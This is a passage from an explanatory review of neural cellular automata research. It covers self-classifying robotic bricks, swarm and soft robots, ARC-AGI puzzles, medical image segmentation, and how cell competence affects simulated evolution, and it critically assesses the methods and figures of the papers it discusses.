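*Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* describes the largest physical NCA discussed here. Each brick is a cube of six circuit boards with a microcontroller, connectors on every face and a light whose color shows the brick's label. The researchers trained a rule in simulation and copied it to all the bricks. Each brick uses the rule to label itself as part of a plane, chair, car, table, house, guitar or boat, much as NCA cells label a digit.

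Each brick has a state of 28 numbers: one that marks the brick as alive, 20 hidden channels and one for each of the seven labels. The brick exchanges its state with up to six neighbors for three seconds, then runs the network once. It sends each message five times because the connections are unreliable, and treats a missing message as mostly zeros.

A brick in a flat surface could belong to a table or to the seat of a chair. In one chair, the bricks first labeled the seat and the backrest as separate tables. The values in a hidden channel then began to differ between back and front, and the label "chair" spread from the backrest to the other bricks. The researchers believe that signals from the backrest caused this change, but they did not test this by altering the hidden channels they observed.

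They built four physical shapes, from a guitar with 26 bricks to a table with 197. In three runs of each shape, every brick reached the correct label, within about 70 seconds in the examples shown. The simulated accuracy of 98.97% is less informative because it was measured on the same 487 shapes used in training. In four tests with altered shapes, the bricks correctly labeled a table with five misplaced legs, a boat with its bridge moved and a smaller plane, but labeled a smaller table as a chair.

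The researchers also disabled 5%, 10% or 15% of the physical bricks. The plane and the boat still did well with 15% disabled, but a single failure in the guitar's neck could cut the shape in two and spoil the result. The disabled bricks sent no signals, which is a milder fault than sending misleading ones.

### Finding and replacing missing bricks

All the results on damage and recovery come from simulation. A damaged table can look like an intact chair, so each cell also received an encoding of the exact shape it should belong to. The cell then output either that no neighbor was missing or that there was damage in one of the six directions.

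The accuracy of over 90% is hard to interpret without separate results for cells next to the damage. If only one cell in ten had a missing neighbor, a rule that always output "no damage" would also be 90% accurate.

The recovery test is more convincing because that rule would never rebuild anything. Starting from a few cells, the program added new cells in the directions the existing cells indicated, and repeated this until no cell signaled damage. With 128 hidden channels, the recovery score was between 0.91 and 0.95 for planes, boats, cars, tables and chairs, but only 0.67 for guitars and 0.64 for houses. With 20 hidden channels, the number used in the physical bricks, scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.68.

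The physical bricks can't move, so a person would have to add the missing ones. The better version would also need several times as many numbers in every message.

### Robots that take their own places

*Distributed Swarm Morphogenesis with Neural Cellular Automata* (Verma, Tzes and Ferrante, 2026) uses an NCA to assemble mobile robots into a formation. One robot stays still as the seed. Every robot in the formation runs the rule on a 5 × 5 patch of cells around itself, using the states its neighbors send. If the rule raises the alpha value of an empty adjacent place above 0.5, the robot announces that place. A free robot moves there, takes over the state computed for that place and starts announcing places too. Separate methods choose among the announced places and prevent collisions.

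The standard 2020 training worked poorly here. In an ordinary NCA, an empty cell can become active as soon as the pattern reaches it, but in the swarm it stays empty until a robot arrives. Verma and colleagues therefore trained the rule further on partly built shapes. At each step, their program kept a random selection of the new cells and erased all activity farther out than the cells next to occupied ones. They then added a penalty for activity outside the target.

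In tests on a tree shape with 250 simulated robots, the average score (1 means the occupied places match the target exactly) rose from 0.583 with standard training to 0.764 with partly built shapes and 0.988 when the penalty was added too. A rule that grows a picture well may therefore need retraining before it can guide physical parts that arrive late and in an unpredictable order.

Eight real quadrotors also formed the letter E and the number 4. They lacked the necessary sensors, so an external tracking system and a central computer calculated what each one would have sensed. Verma and colleagues tested assembly but not the repair of a damaged formation, and they trained a separate rule for each shape.

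### Soft robots

Most soft robots with a shared cell rule exist only in simulation. *Regenerating Soft Robots through Neural Cellular Automata* (Horibe, Walker and Risi, 2021) used an NCA to regrow parts of damaged robots, which regained some of their ability to move. *Neural cellular automata* (Hartl, Levin and Pio-Lopez, 2025) reviews later work in which an evolved NCA controlled simulated microscopic swimmers. The swimmers still moved when many of their actuators were missing or disabled, and the same rule worked on bodies of different sizes. The review describes physical robotics experiments as being at an early stage.

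More recent designs still share one rule but relax an NCA's restriction to local information. In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (2026), every block of a simulated soft robot runs the same network on its own readings and its neighbors'. The network also receives a time signal that repeats every 25 steps, so the blocks can keep a common rhythm without using messages to synchronize.

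*Module Number Adaptive Visual Shape Control for Serial Modular Soft Robots* (2026) describes a physical robot about 875 millimeters long, made of five air-driven modules. The researchers trained a controller on one module and applied it to all five without retraining. A camera records the whole robot, and a program cuts the image into one patch per module. This avoids the delay of passing messages between modules, but the robot depends on a camera and a program that can locate every part.

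### What sharing one rule gains and costs

With a shared rule, a spare part doesn't have to be programmed for a particular position. Any brick can go anywhere in the guitar or the table and work out its label from its neighbors. The cart-pole grid is less flexible because its input and output cells have fixed roles. A replacement part starts without the old part's hidden state, so it has to recover any information it needs from its neighbors.

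Bodies can vary in size because each part's network has the same inputs however many parts there are. The experiments support this within limits. Pathak and colleagues' network scored 37% lower for moving forward when the number of limbs doubled, and the brick rule misclassified a small table as a chair.

The main drawback for control is delay. If the physical bricks needed 50 rounds of messages per decision, as the cart-pole controller does, and each round took three seconds, each push would take two and a half minutes. Better connections would shorten each round, but a larger body would still need more rounds. Sending the observations to every cell or using a camera reduces the delay, but gives up some of the independence that makes a decentralized body attractive.

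Sharing also puts any flaw in the rule into every part. If the rule trained by Variengien and colleagues mainly passes information to the right, as they think, replacing a broken cell would not help, because the new cell would have the same bias. Copies of a part protect against failures that affect one part at a time, but not against an error that all of them produce in the same situation. Training a separate rule for each part might avoid shared errors, but the parts might then be unable to use one another's signals.

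## How well do neural cellular automata reason and process images?

An NCA that grows a lizard builds the same picture every time, so training can store the whole picture in the update rule. With puzzles and medical scans, the cells receive a new input in each run, which determines the correct output. The digit classifier also had to handle new inputs, but all its cells had to output the same label, one of ten. In the tasks below, different cells usually have to output different answers, and in the puzzles a single wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong.

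### Learning a puzzle from a few examples

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, is a collection of puzzles that AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored input and output grids, typically three, followed by a test input. The solver has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs and apply it to the test input, and gets two attempts. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colors. People find the puzzles fairly easy, but each has its own rule, so developers can't prepare a program for each one in advance. The scores below are for the original version, ARC-AGI-1.

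In 2025, two teams trained a separate NCA for each puzzle. In *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI*, Xu and Miikkulainen (2025) gave each cell ten color channels and 20 hidden channels. Their program writes an example's input grid into the color channels, lets the cells update for 10 steps, and compares the colors with the correct output after every step. It then backpropagates the errors to adjust the update rule, and repeats this process for 800 rounds. Finally, it runs the trained rule on the test grid and takes the color with the highest value in each cell as that cell's answer.

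Each rule has just over 10,000 parameters and takes a few minutes to train on one consumer graphics card. Training starts from scratch for every puzzle, so nothing learned on one puzzle can help with another. *ARC-NCA* (Guichard, Reimers and colleagues, 2025) took the same approach with a standard NCA and four versions of EngramNCA, whose cells have private memory channels.

### How far must a signal travel to fill a shape?

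In one of the puzzles, the solver has to color the inside of every closed outline yellow. Take this small grid, where # is a wall and a dot is an empty cell:

```
. . . . . . .
. # # o # # .
. # . . . # .
. # . . . # .
. # . . . # .
. # # # # # .
. . . . . . .
```

The nine cells inside should turn yellow if the cell marked o is a wall and stay as they are if it is empty. The middle cell perceives nine empty cells in both cases, so it needs information from farther away.

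A local rule could send a signal inward from the edge of the grid. Every empty cell that receives the signal passes it up, down, left and right, and walls block it. The signal must not move diagonally, or it would slip between wall cells that touch only at their corners. If the edge cells have the signal at step 1 and o is empty, the signal reaches o at step 2, the middle cell at step 4 and the two bottom corners of the interior at step 6.

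If o is a wall, the signal never arrives. But a cell that hasn't received the signal can't tell whether it is still on its way or will never come. The rule could avoid this problem by turning all empty cells yellow at first and letting the signal change the outside cells back to empty.

On a 20 × 20 grid, a corridor one cell wide can wind back and forth for about 200 cells. A signal could need about 200 steps to travel through it, while Xu and Miikkulainen's cells had 10 steps.

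The NCA that Xu and Miikkulainen trained on this puzzle learned the examples but colored the test grid incorrectly, and they think it memorized the examples. Their training method may also have discouraged the solution above, because a rule that first turns everything yellow is penalized at every step until the outside cells change back. They acknowledge that checking every step could exclude solutions with more complex dynamics, but they had found that checking only the last step made training less stable.

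Guichard and colleagues had more success with a similar puzzle, in which crossing lines divide the grid into closed and open regions. An EngramNCA spread green through the whole grid, and the cells in closed regions then changed to the correct color.

### How many puzzles did they solve?

| | Xu and Miikkulainen | Guichard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles left out | 138 that change the size of the grid, 90 with a new color in the test grid | Those that change the size of the grid |
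| Puzzles attempted | 172 | 262 |
| Solved by a single design | 13.4% (23 puzzles) | 6.5% to 12.9% |

The similar percentages are misleading because Xu and Miikkulainen left out more puzzles. In their design, each color has its own channel, so a rule is not trained on colors missing from the examples. If the 90 puzzles with new colors counted as failures, their score would be 23 out of 262, or 8.8%, compared with 10.7% for the standard NCA that Guichard and colleagues trained.

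The two teams may have used the same puzzles. Xu and Miikkulainen used the 400 public training puzzles, and removing the 138 that change size leaves 262. Guichard and colleagues say their puzzles came from the public evaluation set, but their count is also 262, so this is uncertain.

Guichard and colleagues also combined designs. The best pair solved 15.3% of the puzzles within the two attempts allowed for each. Their 17.6% score for four designs is not valid because it counts a puzzle as solved if any of four answers is right. Enlarging the hidden layers of the best design raised its score from 12.9% to 16.1%. The design did about as well when they padded every grid to 30 × 30 to include puzzles whose grids change size.

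Overfitting was the most common failure in Xu and Miikkulainen's experiments. In 95 puzzles the rule matched the examples almost perfectly, but more than 80 of these rules failed the test. The rest made up about half of the 23 successes. In another 48 puzzles, over 90% of the cells in the final grid were correct. This doesn't necessarily mean the rules were close to a solution, because many puzzles change only a few cells, so a rule that copied the input could also score above 90%.

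Some of the failures in the other study were closer to correct. One grid had three wrong cells in wide open areas. Another was correct at one point, but its cells kept updating and settled with one cell wrong. Accepting slightly larger errors would have raised the five designs' scores by 2.6 to 6.5 percentage points.

A rule trained on small patterns can sometimes work on larger grids. Xu and Miikkulainen trained a rule on small spirals, and it drew a spiral on a 100 × 100 grid. It did so more reliably after training with 30 steps instead of 10. The lines near the end of a growing spiral are enough to determine how a cell there should update, so the total size matters little. Nearby lines don't show whether a cell is inside a closed outline.

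### The comparison with large language models

Guichard and colleagues compared their results with the large language model GPT-4.5, which scored 10.3% at $0.29 per puzzle. They estimated that their own models cost $0.0003 to $0.0005. GPT-4.5 was easy to match even in May 2025. They also report that OpenAI's o3 had scored 41% to 53% by April, and up to 87.5% with far more computing.

Large models have since come close to solving this version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 has a verified score of 97.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro has a verified score of 98%, at $0.52 per puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

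The cost comparison is uneven because it sets the price of a commercial service against the price of electricity alone, leaving out the cost of the NCA's graphics card. At the local rate of $0.37 per kilowatt-hour, the NCA's $0.0003 would run a 200-watt card for about 15 seconds. The low cost is still an advantage, but the NCA solves only one puzzle in eight, so it is not a substitute for a model that solves nearly all of them.

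The training data differ even more. Each NCA starts with random parameters and trains on a few pairs of grids, while a language model has trained on an enormous amount of text, which may include discussions of these puzzles. The NCA's successes are therefore more impressive as examples of learning from little data. However, both teams chose their designs while working with public puzzles, and the GPT-4.5 score comes from puzzles that are not public.

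### One rule for many puzzles

The more recent NCA by Etcheverry and colleagues uses a single rule with 3.5 million parameters for all the puzzles. They trained it on many generated examples of ARC puzzles, then trained it further on the examples for each test puzzle. Every cell starts with a list of learned numbers that identifies the puzzle. The program runs the rule 3,264 times per puzzle and takes the most common answers.

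The table compares it with three other small networks built for such puzzles. In all of them, information can cross the grid in a single step.

| Model | Parameters | Estimated computing (trillions of operations) | Solved within two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCA | 3.5 million | 2,400 | 48.8% |
| TRM | 7 million | 3,800 | 44.6% |
| LoopViT, small | 3.8 million | 80 | 60.1% |
| LoopViT, large | 17.6 million | 221 | 65.8% |

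The NCA's score is far above those from 2025, but the larger model, the extra examples and the repeated runs could each explain part of the gain. The small LoopViT is the most useful comparison because it is about the same size, and Etcheverry and colleagues adapted their training procedure partly from it. LoopViT solved more puzzles than the NCA with about a thirtieth of the computing. This suggests that strict locality lowers the score and increases the computing needed on this task, although the designs differ in other ways. The NCA's lead over TRM shows that long-range connections alone don't guarantee a better score.

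### Medical images

Segmentation assigns a label to every pixel, such as "lesion" or "healthy skin". An NCA suits this task because each pixel can have its own cell, which outputs that pixel's label. Lemke and colleagues report that NCAs are often as accurate as leading networks despite being much smaller, and can run on small devices with little memory.

The results for skin lesions in *MedSegDiffNCA* (2025) are more mixed. The model is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it into a segmentation, with an NCA as its network. Its score is the Dice coefficient:

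Dice = 2 × shared area / (predicted area + true area)

If the predicted and true lesions each cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them, the Dice score is 2 × 80 / (100 + 100), or 80%. The basic version has 139,000 parameters and scored 63.7%. Adding attention raised the score to 68.5%. A version that works at several resolutions reached 83.9% with slightly more parameters.

The size of the gap to MedSegDiff, a larger diffusion model, is uncertain. Its listed Dice score of 91.3% comes from earlier publications, not from a new test under the same conditions. It is also listed with an intersection over union of 93.2%. This measure divides the area shared by the predicted and true lesions by the total area they cover, and it can never exceed Dice for the same predictions, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong or come from a different model or test.

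Using several resolutions improves results because it reduces the number of cells that information must cross. A pixel in the middle of a dark patch may need information about the patch's outline, which could be a hundred cells away at full resolution but only a few cells away on a coarser grid. According to *OctreeNCA* (2025), the memory needed for training had limited plain NCAs to 96 × 96 images. Med-NCA, a two-level design, made it possible to train on 320 × 320 images with 6.8 gigabytes of memory.

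*OctreeNCA* goes further by using a series of grids, the coarsest of which spreads information across the whole image in a few steps. According to its title, it can segment 184-megapixel images on consumer hardware. If such an image were square, a signal in a plain NCA would need over 13,000 steps to cross it. These designs keep the small shared rules but let information move more than one pixel at a time.

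There is less evidence about degraded images. Citing a 2023 study, Lemke and colleagues report that NCAs are more robust to certain types of data drift, where images differ from those used in training, as they might with another hospital's patients. This doesn't show that an NCA handles every kind of blur or noise better. A direct test would train an NCA and a standard network on the same scans, then add measured amounts of blur and noise and compare the two models' errors.

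A doctor might also want a warning when the output is unreliable. *Measuring Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a segmentation NCA trained on five medical benchmarks to study such warnings. The researchers used the same settings for all five, rather than tuning for the best accuracy on each, because they needed the model to make enough errors.

### Storing a task as a pattern

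All these NCAs learn a new task by changing the rule's parameters. Guichard and Nichele (2026), in *MetaLearnNCA*, left the parameters unchanged and stored the task on the grid. Their system has two NCAs. One classifies images, while the other writes a pattern that tells the first how to classify them. The pattern has 24 channels on a 28 × 28 grid, or 18,816 numbers, and starts out random. The system learns a task with ten classes as follows:

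1. The classifier labels a few example images, reading the pattern as an extra input.
2. The program computes the error at every pixel of the drawn characters.
3. The second NCA spreads these errors between neighboring cells and writes a new pattern for each example.
4. The program averages these patterns into one and repeats the process, five times in all.

The finished pattern then stays fixed while the classifier labels new images. Guichard and Nichele trained both rules beforehand on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. They compared the system with two standard methods, again using ten examples per class. ProtoNet compares each image with the average of each class, and FOMAML adjusts a network's parameters for each new task.

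| Images | MetaLearnNCA | ProtoNet | FOMAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot (used in training) | 96.1% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| MNIST digits | 89.7% | 79.2% | 72.4% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 51.3% | 35.4% | 36.2% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 54.4% | 31.6% | 50.5% |
| USPS digits | 65.0% | 55.5% | 69.8% |
| Organs in medical scans (MedMNIST) | 26.4% | 26.0% | 34.2% |

It did best on three of the five new collections. Guichard and Nichele acknowledge that they can't tell whether this result comes from the cellular learning process, the stored pattern or the mask that makes the system ignore the background. The low score on medical scans shows that success with characters doesn't carry over to every kind of image.

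They then damaged the stored pattern by replacing circular patches with random noise in all 24 channels. Each patch had a radius of 4 pixels and covered about 6.4% of the grid.

| Damaged circles | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| One | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| Two | 81.8% | 18.2% |

Errors roughly triple with each additional circle, though Guichard and Nichele describe the system as resilient. Results also varied much more between runs with two circles, and heavier damage lowered accuracy toward chance.

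The system works despite the damage because other parts of the stored pattern still hold enough information. It does not repair the damage, as an NCA does when it regrows a lizard's leg, because the classifier can read the pattern but not change it. To repair the pattern, the second NCA would have to run again on the labeled examples, which Guichard and Nichele did not test.

Storing a task in fixed places also makes the system sensitive to position. An ordinary NCA has no coordinates, so it should label a digit the same way wherever the digit lies on an empty grid. In MetaLearnNCA, however, shifting an image moves it relative to the stored pattern. With five examples per class, accuracy on MNIST digits was 84.4% after a one-pixel shift, about the same as without a shift, but fell to 59.0% after a four-pixel shift.

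### When are local rules an advantage?

Local rules work best when cells can build the answer in small steps, each based on nearby information. Mazes are the clearest example. Etcheverry and colleagues trained a 10,000-parameter NCA only on 9 × 9 mazes, and it solved all 1,000 test mazes, which measured 201 × 201. DeepThink, an earlier network with 784,000 parameters, solved 74%. The NCA's cells first explored many paths at once, then erased the dead ends.

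Erasing a dead end requires very little information. A corridor cell that has only one open neighbor and isn't the start or the goal can't be on the path between them. Once it is erased, the next cell may become a dead end too. The same rule therefore works in a maze of any size, given enough steps. The largest mazes took up to 13,000 steps.

The maze solver could also repair damage. When researchers erased circles of cells halfway through a run, the cells recomputed the missing parts of the path. The walls and endpoints are in channels that the rule can't change, so the damage erased only the partial solution and left the maze intact. When cells with high-confidence outputs updated less often, repairing the damage and finishing the maze took about half as many cell updates.

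Sudoku is harder for local rules because each digit must differ from others up to eight cells away. On a set of very difficult puzzles, the NCA solved 75.6% in a single run and 92.7% when the program chose the run with the highest confidence out of 512. PTRM, a network that isn't restricted to neighbors, solved 87.3% in one run and 98.8% with 100 runs. The NCA used less than a quarter as much computation as PTRM in a single run, but slightly more in the repeated runs.

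Neural cellular automata also recognize objects in photographs more accurately when each cell perceives a larger area. Spitznagel and Keuper raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 73% by enlarging this area and adding connections to the network. The best standard networks reach 99.5%.

Working from pixels adds another difficulty because a single symbol can cover hundreds of cells. Etcheverry and colleagues trained an NCA to read a picture of a Sudoku with handwritten digits and draw the solution. It solved 87.8% of the easy puzzles but only 18.9% of the hard ones, which it had not been trained on. They suggest adding a few long-range connections to mostly local designs, which could shorten the delays in Sudoku and image tasks.

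## How does the competence of cells change evolution?

When a lizard pattern repairs itself, many different states end in the same picture. In an evolving population, this kind of correction would come between what an individual inherits and what natural selection acts on. If the cells fix a fault before the body is complete, an individual with a faulty plan can do as well as one with a good plan. Levin (2023), in *Darwin's agential materials*, argues that biologists have not explored this effect enough. Cells descend from single-celled organisms that already had many abilities of their own, so they are not passive building material.

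In the simulations below, the genotype is the information an individual inherits and passes on, and the phenotype is the body that develops from it. Competence is the cells' ability to change the body before the program measures the body's fitness. The genotypic fitness is the score the body would get if the cells did nothing, and the phenotypic fitness is the score it actually gets.

### An embryo that sorts its own cells

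The simplest of these models, which is not an NCA, comes from Shreesha and Levin (2023), *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model*. It represents an embryo as a row of 50 cells. The genome gives each cell a whole number from 1 to 50, which stands for the cell's preferred position between head and tail. In the ideal body, the numbers are in ascending order.

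Hardwired embryos keep the cell order they inherit. In competent embryos, neighboring cells that are in the wrong order can swap places, up to a fixed number of times called the competence level. Offspring inherit the original order, so an embryo can't pass on the improvements its cells made.

Fitness depends on how many pairs of cells, adjacent or not, are in the right order. The example below uses the share of correctly ordered pairs as the score, so a descending row scores 0, a random one about 0.5 and an ascending one 1. The embryo in the example is a row of five cells, which has ten pairs, and it may make two swaps, working from the left.

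| Stage | Row | Pairs in order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 3 1 5 2 4 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| After swapping 3 and 1 | 1 3 5 2 4 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 |
| After swapping 5 and 2 | 1 3 2 5 4 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |

The genotypic fitness is 0.6 and the phenotypic fitness is 0.8. Each swap corrects exactly one pair, because the two cells keep their order relative to all the others.

In each generation, the program kept the fittest 10% of 100 embryos, judged by their phenotypes. It refilled the population by combining parts of two parents' rows and gave each embryo a 60% chance of a mutation. The table shows how many generations the best embryo took to reach a given phenotypic fitness.

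| Swaps allowed | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (hardwired) | 10 | 42 | 72 | 250 |
| 20 | 9 | 36 | 55 | 93 |
| 100 | 5 | 19 | 26 | 37 |
| 400 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A row of 50 has 1,225 pairs, so 20 swaps can correct less than 2% of them. Even so, they cut the time needed to reach a perfect body from 250 generations to 93. The hardwired population took 178 of its 250 generations to gain the last 0.03 of the score, and a few swaps can fix those last errors.

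### A head start

Competence can produce these numbers without making the inherited rows improve faster. If every embryo may make 20 swaps and has more than 20 pairs out of order, the swaps correct 20 pairs in each. The ranking stays the same, so the program selects the same parents as it would without swaps. Competence brings the whole population closer to a perfect body but leaves the search for better genomes unchanged. The measured genotypes fit this account. They improved together with the hardwired ones for a few generations, then leveled off.

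The comparison also counts generations rather than work. An embryo that makes 400 swaps does far more during development than one that makes none, but the extra work carries no penalty in this experiment.

The head start does matter when competent and hardwired embryos compete. In mixed populations of 200, competent embryos that started at 30% of the population took over within three generations with only 10 swaps each. When they started at 10%, they needed 75 swaps to take over. When they started at 2.5%, or five embryos, they didn't take over even with 95 swaps, the most tested.

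### How correction hides inherited flaws

Suppose two embryos inherit the rows 1 2 4 3 5 and 2 1 4 3 5. Their genotypic scores are 0.9 and 0.8, but with up to two swaps each, both end up as 1 2 3 4 5. Selection can't favor the better genome, because both bodies are in perfect order.

In this model, flaws are hidden only once bodies reach the maximum score. Bodies reach that score sooner with more competence, so populations with more swaps stopped improving their genomes earlier.

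Shreesha and Levin then let the competence level evolve as a gene with values from 1 to 500. The level started between 1 and 15 and settled at about 470 in the best embryo. Within about 20 generations, the correlation between genotypic and phenotypic fitness fell to zero. Almost every embryo had a perfect body by then, so there was little variation in phenotypic fitness left for the genotype to explain.

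Genotypic fitness peaked at 57% and settled at 52%. The inherited plan was probably better than the 52% suggests, because the researchers also calculate that 364 swaps would have been enough to sort it completely. If so, at most 364 of the 1,225 pairs were out of order and about 70% were correct, compared with about 50% in a random row. The 52% therefore seems to be on a different scale from the simple share of correct pairs.

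Shreesha and Levin propose that evolution can become locked into improving competence while selection acts less and less on the rest of the genome. They call this a ratchet. Their experiment supports the early part of this process, but they explain that any competence level above 364 gave the same perfect body, so the later rise to 470 was probably a random walk. To show a continuing ratchet, a model would need a task in which more competence kept improving the body.

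### What if competence has a cost?

The researchers also ran a version that subtracted 0.0001 from an embryo's fitness for each point of competence, so a level of 400 lowered fitness by 0.04. Bodies still became perfect in under 20 generations, but the inherited rows then kept improving over the 3,000-generation run while the competence level fell. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, in which individuals first achieve something by adjusting during their lives and later generations inherit it directly.

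The penalty on competence works because it separates embryos that would otherwise tie. Of two embryos with perfect bodies, the one with the lower competence level scores higher, and it can only build a perfect body at that level if its inherited row has few errors. The effect appeared with penalties as small as 0.0000001 per point, although genomes improved more slowly. Selection in the simulation goes strictly by rank, so even a tiny difference can decide which embryos reproduce. In nature, chance could easily outweigh such a small penalty.

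Shreesha and Levin apply their model to planarians, flatworms that regrow a whole body from a fragment. Planarians accumulate many mutations, yet they reliably grow the correct anatomy. Shreesha and Levin suggest that planarian cells became so good at correcting errors that selection could hardly improve the genome. The simulation shows that this could happen if correction places little burden on the organism, but no one has measured that burden in a living animal.

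The researchers also programmed the cells to put themselves in ascending order, which is the order the fitness function rewards. If it had rewarded a different order, the same swaps could have made bodies less fit. A stronger test would require the population to evolve useful competence rather than start with it.

### When the cells' rule has to evolve too

Hartl, Risi and Levin (2024) ran this test with an NCA in *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence*. The NCA had to form a Czech flag on an 8 × 8 grid, with each cell showing blue, white or red after 25 steps. The genome had a structural part, which set the starting state of every cell (256 numbers), and a functional part, which set the parameters of the shared network (164 or 192 numbers, depending on the design). An evolutionary algorithm with 96 genomes per generation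 replaced gradient training.

The researchers varied the cells' reliability, the probability that a cell carries out the change its network proposes. At 0% reliability the network has no effect, so the genome must specify the flag directly. They also added random noise to every cell's state at each step.

| Noise per step | Reliability with the fastest evolution | Result at 0% reliability |
|---|---|---|
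| 0 | About 0% | Fastest |
| 0.125 | 25% | Slower |
| 0.25 | 50% | Slower |
| 0.375 and 0.5 | 50% | No solution within 2,000 generations |

Competence slowed evolution when there was no noise and helped when there was. It helped because noise accumulates. Over 25 steps, random changes with a standard deviation of 0.5 add up to a standard deviation of about 0.5 × √25 = 2.5, while the program limits cell states to between −3 and 3. Even a perfect starting flag would rarely survive this without correction. At high noise, the experiment therefore compares a system that can do the task with one that hardly can, so it isn't a comparison of how fast the two evolve.

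Evolution was never fastest when the cells were fully reliable, carrying out every change the network proposed. Early in evolution the network is close to random, so following all its proposals destroys even a good starting pattern. The sorting embryo avoids this problem because every swap is an improvement.

The noise level also affected how much competence evolved. When reliability was itself a gene, it usually fell toward 0% at low noise and rose toward 100% at high noise. So selection doesn't always favor more competence, even when competence carries no direct penalty. A few populations kept 100% reliability without any noise, which Hartl and colleagues attribute to an early accident that later generations couldn't easily undo. A harder target also needed more capable cells. For a 9 × 9 smiley face, the functional approach evolved faster than direct encoding only if each cell had at least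 four copies of its decision-making network.

The inherited starting pattern again remained much worse than the finished body, so correction was hiding its flaws, but it improved slowly over many generations. The fitness function gave a bonus of 0.25 for every step at which the whole flag was correct, so an embryo that began close to the flag could earn more. In one pair of runs at a noise level of 0.25, the competent population solved the task in 428 generations and the direct population in 668, but the direct population reached a higher final score, 70.25 against 69. The difference of 1.25 equals the bonus for five steps, which is about the time the competent cells may have needed to finish the flag.

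A reward for finishing early therefore acts like a penalty on competence, but the solutions with better starting patterns were less robust to noise.

### Robustness and a change of target

Hartl and colleagues next tested finished solutions without further evolution. A directly encoded flag decayed as noise accumulated. Competent cells that had evolved at noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5 still did well at higher noise levels and when run for 100 steps instead of 25.

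One competent solution had evolved without any noise, yet it could keep a perfect flag for at least 25 steps at a noise level of about 0.25. At higher noise levels, its average score over 100 steps (correct cells minus wrong ones) stayed above roughly 40 to 50, which means about 52 to 57 of the 64 cells were correct. The average is misleading because some runs kept the flag intact and others quickly lost it.

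The researchers then changed the target to other flags and let evolution continue. Populations with high reliability adapted to a single-color flag in as few as 10 generations and to a two-color flag in as few as 20, whereas evolving the Czech flag from scratch had taken well over 100. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, since the new flags have fewer colors and may be easier to evolve from any starting point. Among populations that had all evolved the Czech flag first, those with higher reliability usually adapted faster, which is better evidence of a benefit. In either case the genomes had to change, so the cells did not work out the new flag by themselves.

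### Flaws that correction can't hide

A competent body can compensate for a bad starting arrangement, but a mutation in the rule that guides this correction may damage every cell's behavior. In *Development necessitates evolutionarily conserved factors*, Chow and Bentley (2025) looked for parts of an NCA's rule that would be especially dangerous to change. They were thinking of early transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off in a young embryo. Some of these, including those made by the homeobox genes, have changed little across very different species.

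The researchers used gradient descent to train a neural cellular automaton to grow a gecko, with two fixed channels marking where the head and tail belong. The network had hidden layers of 100 and 200 units, and the gecko took 60 steps to develop. The researchers identified the 20 units in each layer that were active earliest, then grew geckos with one of these units held at zero throughout development.

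Switching off early units in the first layer distorted the head and eyes, among other changes, but doing the same in the second layer changed the body very little. So some early units are clearly essential, but acting early doesn't by itself make a unit essential.

Chow and Bentley also trained the gecko's rule to grow other shapes and report that the retrained rule kept its early factors and reused its developmental strategies. They conclude that such factors may be fundamental to development, however an organism implements it. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't establish that development requires them. Retraining started from the gecko's parameters, so some reuse was likely, and nothing in the model evolved by mutation and selection. A useful test would be to evolve many rules from random starting points and check whether mutations that affect early units are consistently the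 least likely to survive.

### Variation that patterns pass on

Evolution also needs differences that offspring can inherit. In *Self-Replication, Spontaneous Mutations, and Exponential Genetic Drift in Neural Cellular Automata*, Sinapayen's patterns copied themselves with small inherited changes, though the automaton was not trained to produce them. Descendants diverged exponentially from their ancestors, even when the automaton was deterministic.

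Every pattern uses the same network, so the network is not the genotype here. Ettore Randazzo's review of the paper compares the rule to the physics of the patterns' world and their internal states to DNA. A lineage can evolve through its states only if some changes last, so correction becomes an obstacle. A lizard trained to recover from damage erases changes to its state as it returns to its target. Randazzo notes that deep learning tends to produce worlds with many attractors, and that Sinapayen discusses ways to reduce this tendency.

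*Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (Jain, Reimers and Nichele, 2026) puts the inherited information back into the networks, but gives every cell its own network of just 44 parameters. At each step, a cell may replace its network with a copy of a living neighbor's, and the program randomly changes some of the copied weights. The cells have no target and only have to produce an output that keeps them alive.

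In the long experiments, the population survived all 1,000 steps in each of five runs under 20 of 24 settings. The other four settings combined a lifespan of four steps with a 50% chance per step of replacing the network. The population survived either condition alone, but together they probably left a working network too little time to spread.

Jain and colleagues varied the mutation rate in smaller runs. When each copied weight had a 2% chance of changing, many visible cell types coexisted but few genomes were distinct. At 80%, the runs had many genomes but one visible type dominated. They suggest that accumulated mutations push the weights so far that the outputs get stuck near their limits, where different networks produce nearly the same value. They have not yet measured the weights to test this.

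As with the hidden flaws in the sorting embryo, very different genotypes produce the same phenotype here, but these cells don't correct errors toward a target. So poor or varied genomes behind uniform bodies are not enough to show that competent cells are responsible. A researcher would also have to block the correction, as Shreesha and Levin did when they scored the inherited rows without any swaps, and check whether the bodies get worse.

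## Can inspecting the local rule predict the collective?

A researcher can't predict a sorting embryo's body from its inherited row alone, because the result also depends on what the cells do. In an NCA, researchers can inspect what each cell does too. The 2020 lizard model's 8,336 parameters, together with the published formula, determine a cell's response to every possible input. Yet researchers usually run the model to find out what hundreds of these cells will do together.

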